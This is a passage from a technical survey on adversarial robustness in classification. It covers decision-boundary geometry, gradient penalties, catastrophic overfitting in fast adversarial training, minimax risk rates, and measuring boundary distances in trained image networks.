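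The first experiment uses a square in the plane. In an inner square covering a quarter of the area, both labels are equally likely, so the data do not determine where the boundary should run. Elsewhere one label has probability 90 per cent, so the best possible accuracy over the whole square is 80 per cent. With 1,000 training points and 2,000 neurons, ordinary training produced a boundary that winds through the inner square to fit individual points. Total variation and adversarial training, both at ε = 0.24, produced short boundaries with stretches parallel to the axes. With a Euclidean adversary, the boundaries were also short but ran roughly along a diagonal, as expected when the penalty has no preferred direction.

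For images of frogs and ships from CIFAR-10, Lunk and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 neurons on 10,000 examples at ε = 0.0587, about 15 of the 255 brightness levels. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index,

(√d − ‖∇f‖₁/‖∇f‖₂) / (√d − 1),

which is 0 if all components have equal size and 1 if only one is nonzero. Unlike a count of small components, it doesn't change when the whole gradient shrinks.

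| Training method | Hoyer index | Implied ratio of ℓ1 to Euclidean norm, for d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without weight decay | about 0.12 | 49 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 | 45 |
| Total variation | 0.22 | 43 |

The last column gives the dual-norm factor by which the slope for an ℓ∞ adversary exceeds that for a Euclidean one. Here it is measured at the images instead of on the boundary. The factor fell by about a tenth, to roughly its value for a random direction, so these gradients are sparser than those from ordinary training but still spread over most of the pixels.

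Larger networks showed the same tendency. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, even a small ε lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser, with almost no loss of accuracy. ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet behaved similarly, although very few components of their gradients were exactly zero. Two controls on CIFAR-10 provide the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. Stronger weight decay barely changed the Hoyer index, and training against a Euclidean adversary made the networks more robust without raising the index.

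### Curvature of the loss

A gradient penalty relies on the loss being close to linear out to distance ε, so another approach is to penalise departures from linearity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with curvature regularisation. They compared the loss gradient at an input with the gradient a short step away, roughly in the direction of an attack, and penalised the squared length of the difference. Local linearity penalties instead use the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the perturbation radius. This gap is ω(ε) measured at a single input.

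Both target the curvature of the loss, which differs from the curvature of the decision boundary. If the loss near the boundary is a function h(t) of the signed distance t, its second derivative is h″(t) across the boundary and has size |h′|κᵢ along the boundary in the direction with principal curvature κᵢ. For the cross-entropy loss of a logistic score with width τ, h″ is 1/(4τ²) and |h′| is 1/(2τ) at the boundary.

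| Boundary | Curvature of the boundary | τ | Second derivative of the loss across the boundary | Second derivative along the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Circle of radius 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |

The loss can be very curved near a straight boundary and nearly linear near a sharply curved one. In this example, only the loss's curvature perpendicular to the boundary matters for a Euclidean adversary, because the best attack moves in that direction and changes t by exactly ε, whatever the values of κᵢ.

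Penalising the curvature of the loss may still flatten a boundary indirectly. The boundary's curvature equals the second derivative of the loss along the boundary, divided by the length of the gradient. Lowering the second derivative without changing the gradient's length therefore flattens the boundary, but a penalty that shrinks both by the same factor leaves the boundary's curvature unchanged.

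Later work has used linearity penalties mainly to stabilise fast adversarial training. One family penalises misalignment between loss gradients at nearby points. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists these penalties among the remedies that help in practice, but adds that the instability has reappeared in another form after each new remedy.

### When the linear step is too long

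Standard adversarial training searches for each attack in several steps, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and returns to the permitted set after every step. Fast adversarial training takes only one step. For an ℓ∞ adversary, this step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best attack on the linear approximation of the loss.

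The first-order approximation holds only while the gradient changes little over the step. If the second derivative of the loss has size C, the quadratic correction is about ε²C/2 and the linear term is ε‖∇ℓ‖\*, so ε is too large once it is comparable to ‖∇ℓ‖\*/C. This limit depends on the network, so it can drop below a fixed ε during training.

The result is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the one-step attack it trains on but loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. This can happen when the network mislabels a thin slice of input space between a training input and the end point of its one-step attack. The slice adds two pieces of decision boundary, which raises the true first-order term, but the attack jumps over the slice, so the training loss stays low.

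Pan trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saw accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fall from 45 to 0.5 per cent within one epoch, or pass through the training data. Saving the weights every 100 batches showed what changed during the collapse:

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
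| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means that the one-step attack had become perpendicular to the direction in which the network was vulnerable. The network was then in effect training on clean images, which fits the rise in ordinary accuracy. Weak tests also overstated the network's robustness. Its robust accuracy measured 86 per cent under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255.

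Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely changes the training loss. Along a straight path from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5 per cent, while robustness fell by 69 to 77 per cent. Gradient descent therefore did little to reverse the drift. Images with small margins lost their robustness first, and about a sixth of the initially robust images lost theirs at least 100 batches before the median image.

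Other accounts concern what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it previously used for more than one class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. Both accounts are compatible with the loss of linearity, since each describes a network that treats the one-step perturbation as a special case.

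*SORA* (2026) surveys several remedies, including random starting points for the attack, step sizes that adapt during training, and stronger starting points built from earlier perturbations. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. Combined with a penalty on the difference between clean and perturbed outputs, it prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Without the reset, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

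### Repeating small adversarial steps

Training at one large radius can also give way to many steps at a small one. The scheme that Bungert and colleagues propose for this starts from the Bayes region A₀. Given a region Aₖ, the next region Aₖ₊₁ is the A that minimises

(1/ε) ∫ over the points where A and Aₖ differ of dist(x, ∂Aₖ) ρ dx + Per(A, ε).

The first term replaces standard risk. It uses the current classifier's predictions as labels and penalizes changing a prediction more when the point is far from the current boundary.

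We can read off the motion from a small displacement s of the boundary. The first term costs ρs²/(2ε) per unit of area, and the perimeter changes by about s(∂_νρ + ρH). The sum is smallest at

s = −ε(H + ∂_ν log ρ).

If each step counts as time ε, the boundary moves at speed −(H + ∂_ν log ρ), which is weighted mean curvature flow. Without the distance factor, moving the boundary by s would add a term ρ|s|/ε, which for small ε always exceeds the resulting decrease in perimeter, so a smooth boundary would never move.

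The theorem assumes a bounded, convex domain, continuously differentiable class densities, a data density bounded away from zero, and a Bayes region with a twice differentiable boundary inside the domain. As ε tends to 0, the sequence of regions converges to the flow in volume and in Hausdorff distance, up to the first time the flow becomes singular, for instance when a region vanishes or pinches in two. When several regions minimise the objective, the scheme selects one by solving a convex problem for a score and taking the points where the score is positive. The hard part of the proof is that ε is both the time step and the width of the shells, so the errors from both have to vanish together.

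In this scheme the number of steps matters as much as ε. In the disc example, the data density is constant and the Bayes disc has radius 1/2, so the flow gives a radius of √(1/4 − 2T) at time T. With ε = 0.01, the disc shrinks to a radius of about 0.22 after ten steps, and its standard risk rises from 0.25 to 0.30. It disappears after two or three more steps. The scheme measures each step only from the previous region, so nothing keeps the boundary near the Bayes boundary, and the user has to choose when to stop.

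Standard methods for computing the distances require a lot of computation in high dimensions, so Bungert and colleagues suggest fast attacks that approximate the smallest successful perturbation. The theorem is about unrestricted regions, not networks.

### Random perturbations instead of the worst case

Probabilistically robust learning, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2022, weakens the adversary by drawing random perturbations of each input and counting an error only if more than a share p of them are misclassified. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues found a flaw in this definition in *It Begins with a Boundary* (2026). A misclassified input adds nothing to the risk if enough of its neighbours are classified correctly, so a classifier can have zero risk while being wrong on an actual data point. Their modified version counts every misclassified input and adds a probabilistic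 perimeter, which is the probability mass of correctly classified inputs for which more than a share p of the perturbations are misclassified.

When the boundary is smooth, the densities are continuous and perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε, this perimeter divided by ε tends to a constant σ times the weighted boundary measure as ε goes to zero. The first-order term therefore has the same form as before, scaled by σ. σ is the distance from the ball's centre, as a fraction of ε, at which a flat boundary cuts off a share p of the ball. It is 1 when p = 0, the worst-case adversary, and 0 when p is at least one half.

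For p = 0.1, σ falls from 0.69 in the plane to 0.023 in 3,072 dimensions, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre. The penalty in 3,072 dimensions is then as strong as that of a worst-case adversary with a fortieth of the radius.

With the sharp cut-off at p, a best region also may not exist. Bungert and colleagues therefore use a penalty that rises gradually, equal to the smaller of s/p and 1, where s is the share of successful perturbations. A best region then always exists, and σ stays positive for every p. The lowest modified risk tends to the lowest adversarial risk as p tends to 0, and to the Bayes risk as p grows without limit. The original version doesn't interpolate between these two risks, because its risk tends to zero for every classifier as p grows.

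The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with the gradual penalty and random ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, then tested on random perturbations and on a ten-step PGD attack of the same size.

| p | Version | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under random perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Original | 88.28% | 85.61% | 0.19% |
| 0.1 | Modified | 88.15% | 85.96% | 0.14% |
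| 0.3 | Original | 89.97% | 88.62% | 7.20% |
| 0.3 | Modified | 90.43% | 88.70% | 11.80% |
| 0.5 | Original | 90.74% | 88.94% | 1.99% |
| 0.5 | Modified | 91.51% | 88.94% | 1.93% |

The near-total failure under PGD is expected with such a weak first-order penalty. The order of the rows is unexpected because p = 0.3 did best, even though a smaller p means a stronger penalty. The paper notes that its training algorithm has difficulty with very small values of p. It also reports misclassified images with mostly well-classified neighbours under both versions, although the modified risk should rule them out, and attributes this to estimating a high-dimensional average from a limited number of random perturbations.

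## The cost of the boundary when the classifier is learned from data

Someone training a classifier doesn't know the class densities, so they have to use n labeled inputs to estimate η(x), the probability that an input at x has label 1. Errors in this estimate can reduce accuracy by misplacing the decision boundary, and can also reduce robustness by adding boundary that the Bayes classifier doesn't have.

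### Susceptibility is about twice the first-order term

Boundary susceptibility is the data mass of both shells, regardless of the true labels. For small ε it is about twice the first-order term, which counts only one label in each shell. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) call the susceptibility "boundary volume" and account for the same factor of two by dividing it by 2ε to define Gaussian surface area.

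A classifier's adversarial excess risk is its adversarial risk minus the standard risk of the Bayes classifier. By checking each input separately, Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversarial excess risk is at least half the sum of excess standard risk and susceptibility, and at most the whole sum. At a given input, let Δ = |η − 1/2|, so that the lowest possible error probability there is 1/2 − Δ.

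- If the input is not susceptible, the adversary cannot change the prediction. The excess is 0 if the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier and 2Δ if it disagrees, as it would be without an adversary.
- If the input is susceptible, the adversary can force an error whatever the true label is. The error probability is 1, so the excess is 1/2 + Δ.

A susceptible input adds 1 to the susceptibility and either 0 or 2Δ to the excess standard risk. It also adds 1/2 + Δ to the excess adversarial risk. Since Δ is at most 1/2, this is at least half the sum of the first two contributions and at most the whole sum. Close to a smooth Bayes boundary, Δ is nearly 0, so the excess adversarial risk is about half the susceptibility, which agrees with the first-order term.

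### Smoothness and margin

How much boundary a learned classifier needs depends on how η behaves near 1/2. For a one-dimensional input, η is a curve that crosses 1/2 at each Bayes boundary point. Zhang and colleagues describe this curve with two exponents, following *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007).

The smoothness exponent β limits how abruptly η can change. For β up to 1, η changes by at most a constant times s^β over a distance s. For larger β, η stays within a constant times s^β of a Taylor polynomial.

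The margin exponent α limits how much data lies where the labels are almost equally likely. The share of inputs with Δ ≤ t is at most a constant times t^α. The margin Δ is a difference in probability, not a distance to the boundary. If a label's probability crosses 1/2 with nonzero slope, then α = 1. The exponent drops to 1/2 if the probability flattens at the crossing the way s|s| does at s = 0.

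Without an adversary, the two exponents determine how fast a classifier can learn. If an estimate of η is off by t, it gives the wrong label only to inputs with Δ ≤ t. Their share is at most of order t^α and each costs at most 2t, so the excess standard risk is of order t^(1+α). The best estimates are off by about n^(−β/(2β+d)), which gives a rate of

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

Audibert and Tsybakov proved that no method improves on this rate and that plug-in classifiers attain it. A plug-in classifier estimates η and predicts 1 wherever the estimate is at least 1/2. Earlier work had suggested that these classifiers generally converged more slowly than methods that directly minimise the error on the sample.

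### The best guaranteed rate with an adversary

Zhang and colleagues ask how low an adversarial excess risk a learning method can guarantee for every distribution with given α and β. This is the minimax rate. Up to constant factors, it is the statistical rate above plus a radius term:

- ε if αβ > 1, or if αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1;
- ε log(e/ε) if αβ = 1 and β > 1;
- ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1.

On the critical line αβ = 1, the paper's displayed formula gives the linear term only for β < 1, so it omits the case α = β = 1. The proof and a later remark include this case.

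| β | α | αβ | Radius term | Reduction when ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | ε^0.5 | 100-fold |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ε^0.75 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | ε log(e/ε) | 5,300-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ε | 10,000-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | ε | 10,000-fold |

The theorem assumes that the inputs have a density on the unit cube that lies between two positive constants, that αβ ≤ d, and that α min(1, β) ≤ 1. If α min(1, β) > 1, η cannot cross 1/2 inside the cube, and a constant classifier is best at every radius.

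More data reduces only the statistical term. The radius term remains even when the distribution is known, because in the worst case every classifier either incurs adversarial risk near some boundary or makes classification errors by leaving that boundary out.

η may also be smoother along some coordinates than along others. The statistical term then depends on the harmonic mean of the exponents, and the radius term on the smallest exponent alone. With exponents of 1/2 and 1, for example, the statistical term uses 2/3 and the radius term uses 1/2. Extra smoothness in the second coordinate would reduce the amount of data needed but leave the order of the radius term unchanged.

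For equal exponents and αβ < 1, the two terms balance when ε is of order n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)). With β = 1 and 10,000 inputs, that radius is about 0.002 in one dimension and 0.2 in ten, ignoring constants. So in ten dimensions, the shortage of data adds more to the risk than the adversary does, unless the adversary can move inputs about a fifth of the way across the cube.

### Erase an alternation or keep it

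The fractional power comes from stretches of input space where the better label alternates, such as a stretch of width h in which η is about h^β above 1/2 on one part and about h^β below it on another.

The classifier can give the whole stretch one label. It then mislabels a width of order h, where the excess error per input is about h^β, so the excess standard risk rises by order h^(β+1). Alternatively, it can use both labels, which puts a boundary point in the stretch and exposes inputs of total mass about ε. Either choice therefore raises the risk by at least the smaller of h^(β+1) and ε, up to a constant.

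The margin condition limits how many such stretches a distribution can contain. Together, M stretches hold a share Mh of the data, and Δ is of order h^β or less on all of them, so Mh can be at most of order h^(αβ). M can therefore be at most of order h^(αβ−1). If αβ < 1, this maximum grows without bound as the stretches get narrower.

The worst width makes erasing and keeping equally expensive, which happens at h = ε^(1/(β+1)). Multiplying the cost per stretch by the number of stretches gives

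ε · h^(αβ−1) = ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

For β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.0001, the worst width is 0.01. The distribution can have ten such stretches, which together add about 0.001 to the adversarial risk, whereas a single boundary point would add about 0.0001.

On the critical line αβ = 1, the same count allows only about one stretch at each width. If β > 1, one distribution can have a sequence of stretches, each half as wide as the one before. Zhang and colleagues build such a distribution from the curve t^β cos(2π log₂(1/t)), up to constants, which oscillates faster as t approaches 0. Every stretch wider than ε^(1/(β+1)) contributes about ε, and there are about log(1/ε) of them, which produces the logarithm. If β ≤ 1, this curve would leave more data near η = 1/2 than the margin condition permits.

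### Why each fixed boundary still has a linear expansion

The minimax rate is consistent with the linear expansion for a smooth boundary, even though a fractional power of ε is much larger than ε when ε is small. The expansion applies to a fixed distribution and classifier as ε shrinks. The minimax rate is computed for the worst distribution at each ε, and that distribution changes with ε.

For the distribution with ten stretches of width 0.01, the best classifier keeps all ten at radii below about 0.0001, and its excess risk is proportional to ε, in line with the expansion. At larger radii it erases them, and the excess risk levels off at about 0.001. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the worst distribution instead has 100 stretches of width 0.0001, and its risk curve is ten times as steep at zero. The upper envelope of all these curves follows ε^0.75. Each curve has a finite slope at zero, but the slopes have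 no common upper bound.

### Smoothing more than accuracy requires

To attain the minimax rate, Zhang and colleagues divide the cube into cells of side h, fit a polynomial to the labels in each cell, and predict 1 wherever the polynomial is at least 1/2. The side h is the bandwidth. For standard risk alone, the best choice is of order n^(−1/(2β+d)). With an adversary, it is the larger of

n^(−1/(2β+d)) and ε^(1/(β+1)).

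If αβ < 1, small cells retain many alternations and add about ε · h^(αβ−1) to the susceptibility, a term that grows as h shrinks. Large cells blur η and add about h^(β(1+α)) to the standard risk. The two terms are equal at h = ε^(1/(β+1)).

For β = 1, the bandwidth is at least of order √ε. When the densities are known, the best boundary has its ripples smoothed and corners rounded on the same scale, because the same two effects compete there. At ε = 0.01, the cells should be about 0.1 wide, ten times the perturbation radius. In adversarial regression, which aims to estimate a continuous function, a bandwidth of order ε is enough.

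Because α and β are unknown in practice, the procedure sets aside about n/log n of the inputs, trains one classifier on the rest for each combination of bandwidths, and keeps the one with the lowest adversarial error on the held-out inputs. If α times the harmonic mean of the smoothness exponents is below d, this attains the minimax rate without an extra logarithmic factor. The practical version, ALPHA, repeats the procedure on several random splits and takes a majority vote.

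### The price of accuracy

A method that must also keep its standard risk low cannot smooth as much. Suppose that its expected excess standard risk may be at most b for every distribution in the class. Zhang and colleagues find the lowest adversarial excess risk that such a method can guarantee when β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1. The budget b must be at least of the order of the statistical rate, because no method can meet a much smaller one. Besides the statistical term, the adversary then adds

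- ε^(αβ) if b ≤ ε^(β(1+α));
- ε · b^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) for b between ε^(β(1+α)) and ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1));
- ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) for any larger b.

A budget of b lets the classifier erase alternations up to a width h, where h^(β(1+α)) = b. With a small budget, the classifier has to keep some alternations of width ε or less, and the adversary can reach the other label from any point inside them. A larger budget lets the classifier remove more of the boundary, which helps until erasing adds as much risk as it removes.

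For β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give the following values, without constants.

| Budget for excess standard risk | Cost of the adversary |
|---|---|
| up to 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.03 |

If ε shrinks to zero more slowly than the radius at which the statistical and radius terms balance, no method can attain the best rates for both standard and adversarial risk. The conflict can be mild. In the paper's one-dimensional example, with the same exponents and ε = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8), while methods that attain the best standard rate have adversarial excess risk of order n^(−1/3). The ratio of these rates is n^(1/24), which reaches 2 only at about 17 million inputs.

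The trade-off is also consistent with the finding that, for a fixed distribution with a regular Bayes boundary, the best adversarial classifier approaches the Bayes classifier as ε shrinks. The trade-off concerns guarantees over a whole class of distributions, and the worst distribution in that class has finer alternations at smaller radii.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues repeated each simulation 100 times, and most simulations used radii from 0 to 0.08. The first used 400 inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with η = 1/2 + (2x − 1)|2x − 1|/4, which crosses 1/2 once and is nearly flat there. Choosing the bandwidth by adversarial error rather than standard error gave a lower adversarial risk, and the advantage grew with the radius. Susceptibility rose sharply under the standard choice, while the adversarial choice raised standard risk only modestly.

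Standard error is a poor guide because the crossing is flat. Mislabeling every input between 0.5 and 0.6 raises the standard risk by only 0.0007, so standard validation can hardly detect false boundaries there. Yet each extra boundary point can expose up to 2ε more of the data to attack.

Another simulation, with 3,000 inputs, tests the trade-off curve. Label 1 is more likely everywhere above x = 0.25 except in two bands about 0.1 wide, around 0.5 and 0.75. Integrating over the bands shows that erasing them raises standard risk by about 0.016 and 0.032, respectively. The simulation used the known distribution to pick the fitted classifier with the lowest adversarial risk within each budget from 0.02 to 0.10. Adversarial risk was nearly constant for small budgets, fell over an intermediate range and then levelled off. This is the expected pattern if larger budgets allow the classifier to erase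 the bands.

When η was rough in one coordinate and linear in the other, using a separate bandwidth for each coordinate clearly lowered the adversarial risk at small radii but made little difference at large ones.

The only real data come from 569 breast tumours, 357 benign and 212 malignant, each described by three measurements of cell nuclei rescaled to between 0 and 1. Every method was trained for a radius of 0.08, and its test error was averaged over 17 radii from 0 to 0.08 and over 100 random splits.

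| Method | Mean test error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% | 0.17 |
| Neural network, adversarial training with PGD | 6.79% | 0.18 |
| Neural network, TRADES | 7.01% | 0.19 |
| Nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning | 8.92% | 0.22 |
| Robust nearest neighbour | 9.61% | 0.24 |

Each test set has about 114 cases, so ALPHA's lead over PGD training is half a case per split. The splits reuse the same 569 tumours, so the standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. The nearest-neighbour methods make at least 40 per cent more errors than ALPHA.

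### Learning a small boundary in reasonable time

Another line of work limits computing time, which the minimax rates don't, and keeps the boundary small by comparing the learned classifier only with classifiers that have little boundary. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, start with half-spaces, whose susceptibility is at most of order ε. They assume the inputs have a log-concave density with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and they allow arbitrary labels.

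Klivans and colleagues used polynomial fitting, which comes within δ of the best half-space's error in time d^Õ(1/δ²), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. But the resulting classifier, a thresholded polynomial, need not be a half-space, and its boundary can be very large. For δ = 0.1, a polynomial of the permitted degree could be the product of 100 coordinates. With Gaussian data and ε = 0.01, this classifier has a susceptibility of 55 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for a half-space through the centre.

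Lange and Vasilyan change the algorithm in three ways:

1. They fit the polynomial under extra constraints, so that random noise seldom changes the predicted label and few inputs have a label that differs from most of their surroundings.
2. They cut the input space into four parallel slabs and use a different threshold in each, because a single threshold may not give low error and low noise sensitivity together. More slabs would add too much boundary between them.
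3. They correct the result locally. If random noise around an input changes its label most of the time, the algorithm flips that label.

The resulting classifier has an error within order δ of the best half-space's and a susceptibility of order ε + δ. The running time is still d^Õ(1/δ²). At radii well below δ, the susceptibility guarantee no longer improves as ε shrinks. The theorem requires δ to be at least d^(−1/7), which is 0.32 for 3,072 dimensions, so it gives no useful accuracy guarantee for images of that size.

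The local correction fails for more complicated regions. For example, if label 1 occupies a band of width ε/100 between two parallel planes, every input in the band looks isolated, so the algorithm erases the band. In November 2026, Lange and colleagues replaced this step and extended the result, for Gaussian data, to all classifiers whose susceptibility is at most Kε at every radius.

Their method gives the polynomial Q(x, a) an extra coordinate a, which stands for a distance. They require Q to change at least as fast with a as it does in any direction of x:

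‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Now let y be any point within ε of x, and move in a straight line from (x, ε) to (y, 0). Along the way a falls by ε while x moves by at most ε, so Q cannot rise. A similar path from (x, −ε) gives the other half of

Q(x, −ε) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, ε).

Two evaluations of Q therefore bound the score at every point the adversary can reach, whereas finding a polynomial's exact maximum over a ball is NP-hard in the worst case. For a random threshold between 0 and 1, the chance that x is susceptible is at most the gap between the two bounds. The algorithm keeps the average gap small while fitting the labels. In the full version, the constraint holds only approximately, and Gaussian smoothing turns it into a bound that holds for most inputs. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra coordinate.

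The learned classifier has susceptibility of order Kε, and its error is within δ of the lowest in the class. If Kε is at most of order δ, the running time is d^Õ(K²/δ²). Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, this matches both the best known time for learning without a robustness guarantee and a lower bound for a broad family of algorithms.

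## Measuring the boundaries of trained networks

We can estimate the first-order term of a trained network from the distance between each test input and the decision boundary, without knowing the data density or locating the whole boundary. Curvature is harder to estimate, and most of the evidence on it comes from samples of a few dozen to a thousand images.

### From distances to a slope

To measure the extra risk at radius ε, one finds the shortest perturbation that changes the label of each correctly classified test input, then divides the number of these perturbations shorter than ε by the number of all test inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness as a function of ε instead of reporting it at a single radius. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) describes such a curve as the distribution of shortest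 distances between the data and the decision boundary. The slope of the extra risk at ε = 0 is the density of these distances at zero. For two classes and a Euclidean adversary, that density is the weighted boundary measure.

An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.3 shows that the boundary is at most 0.3 away, but a shorter perturbation may exist. Attacks therefore overestimate distances and understate risk. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) reduce this error by running several attacks that each search for the shortest successful perturbation, and keeping the shortest one found for each input.

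Certificates, which prove that no perturbation below a certain length succeeds, err in the opposite direction. They give a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, so a risk curve made from them is too high. For example, suppose the network's highest logit (its score for a class before conversion to a probability) exceeds the second highest by F, and no difference between two logits can change by more than L per unit of distance. Then the boundary is at least F/L away.

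Near zero, overestimating distances lowers the estimated slope by the same factor, and underestimating them raises it. If an attack's perturbations are all 10 per cent too long, the estimated slope is about 9 per cent too low. If the Lipschitz constant L is five times the true rate of change, the certified slope is five times the true slope.

Dividing the logit gap by the length of its gradient estimates the distance to the decision boundary as if the network were linear. The attack DeepFool takes a first step based on this estimate, then repeats the calculation from each new point. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, tested DeepFool on four ImageNet classifiers. The first step changed only 8.5 to 39.4 per cent of the labels, whereas it would have changed all of them if the networks were linear. A risk curve based on the first step alone would therefore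 be too high, but it would not be a certified upper bound on the risk. After the repeated steps, the typical perturbation was within 0.6 per cent of the shortest successful one in its direction, though there might be a shorter one in another direction.

### Sampling error and the bend in the curve

With 10,000 test inputs and a slope of 2, moving from ε = 0 to ε = 0.01 adds about 200 errors. The standard deviation of this count is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the estimated slope is 2 ± 0.14, an uncertainty of 7 per cent. At ε = 0.001 there are only about 20 extra errors, and the uncertainty rises to 22 per cent. A larger radius reduces the relative noise but includes more of the second-order term.

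Dividing the extra risk by ε and plotting the result against ε separates the slope from the bend. If the extra risk is aε + bε², the plot is the line a + bε, whose value at ε = 0 is the slope a. Small bends are hard to detect. In the same example, let c be the expected number of errors that the second-order term adds by ε = 0.01. The expected number of new errors is then 200 + c between 0 and 0.01, and 200 + 3c between 0.01 and 0.02. The difference is 2c and its sampling error is about 20, so c has to be around 20 before the bend can be detected. A bend that large already supplies about a tenth of the extra risk at ε = 0.01.

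Another common method is to plot the extra risk against ε on logarithmic axes and read off the exponent, which is 1 if the extra risk grows linearly with ε. An exponent of 1.3 is ambiguous because it could come from an exact power ε^1.3, which has zero slope at ε = 0, or from aε + bε², which has a positive slope there and can look like ε^1.3 over a limited range.

Random noise offers a check that doesn't depend on an attack. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every coordinate and count how often the predicted label changes. For small s, the share of changes is about √(2/π)·s times the weighted boundary measure, the relation that Kane's bound on polynomial classifiers also uses. With a slope of 4.4 and s = 0.001, about 35 of 10,000 predictions would change, and fresh noise on the same inputs improves the estimate. If the slope from an attack is much lower than the slope from noise,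 the attack is probably missing nearby parts of the boundary. (With several classes, the noise estimate is slightly higher even for a perfect attack, because it also counts inputs that the network misclassifies on both sides of an interface.)

### How straight the measured curves are

The closest direct test of a linear first-order term comes from Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017). In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, they calculated the extra risk by subtracting accuracy under attack from ordinary accuracy, and fitted it with Aε^B. They measured ε in grey levels, the 256 brightness steps of an ordinary image file.

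| Data and network | Attack | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, several networks, ε below 0.2 | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet, ε up to 1 | FGSM | 0.99 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | Euclidean version of FGSM | 1.1 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | FGSM | 1.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 20-step PGD | 1.3 |
| MNIST with shuffled labels, training images | FGSM | 1.2 |
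| ImageNet, several networks | One step towards the least likely class | 1.8 to 2.2 |

Cubuk and colleagues explain the exponents near 1 by the gap between the two highest logits. If the logits behave like independent random numbers, the density of this gap is positive at zero, so the share of images with a gap below some small value is proportional to that value. To first order, an attack shrinks the gap by an amount proportional to ε, so the extra risk is also linear in ε.

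This explanation can also be stated geometrically, because an image with a gap of zero lies on the decision boundary. If the gap changed at the same rate around every image, the weighted boundary measure would equal the density of gaps at zero times that rate. In a real network the rate varies, and Cubuk and colleagues use its average.

The last row of the table shows how a weak attack can miss the first-order term. The least-likely-class attack gives a curve with an exponent near 2, which is flat at zero, so someone relying on it would conclude that these networks have no first-order term, even though FGSM reveals one.

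The ImageNet results are also mixed on whether adversarial training lowers the slope. At 0.2 grey levels, every network lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy. Two networks trained on one-step adversarial examples lost more at this radius than NASNet-A, which had ordinary training, even though adversarial training helped at larger radii. Training at a large radius can therefore leave the risk curve steep near zero.

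Newer measurements with a Euclidean adversary show a large drop in the slope. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially at ε = 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They searched for the nearest boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images that both networks classify correctly. The accuracy they report at each radius is the network's ordinary accuracy times the share of these images for which the search found no boundary within that radius. We can therefore recover the number of images with a boundary inside each radius and compute a slope for each range of radii.

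| Range of ε | Ordinary network: images newly reached | Ordinary network: slope | Adversarially trained: images newly reached | Adversarially trained: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 46 | 4.4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 52 | 3.3 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0.6 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 0.3 |

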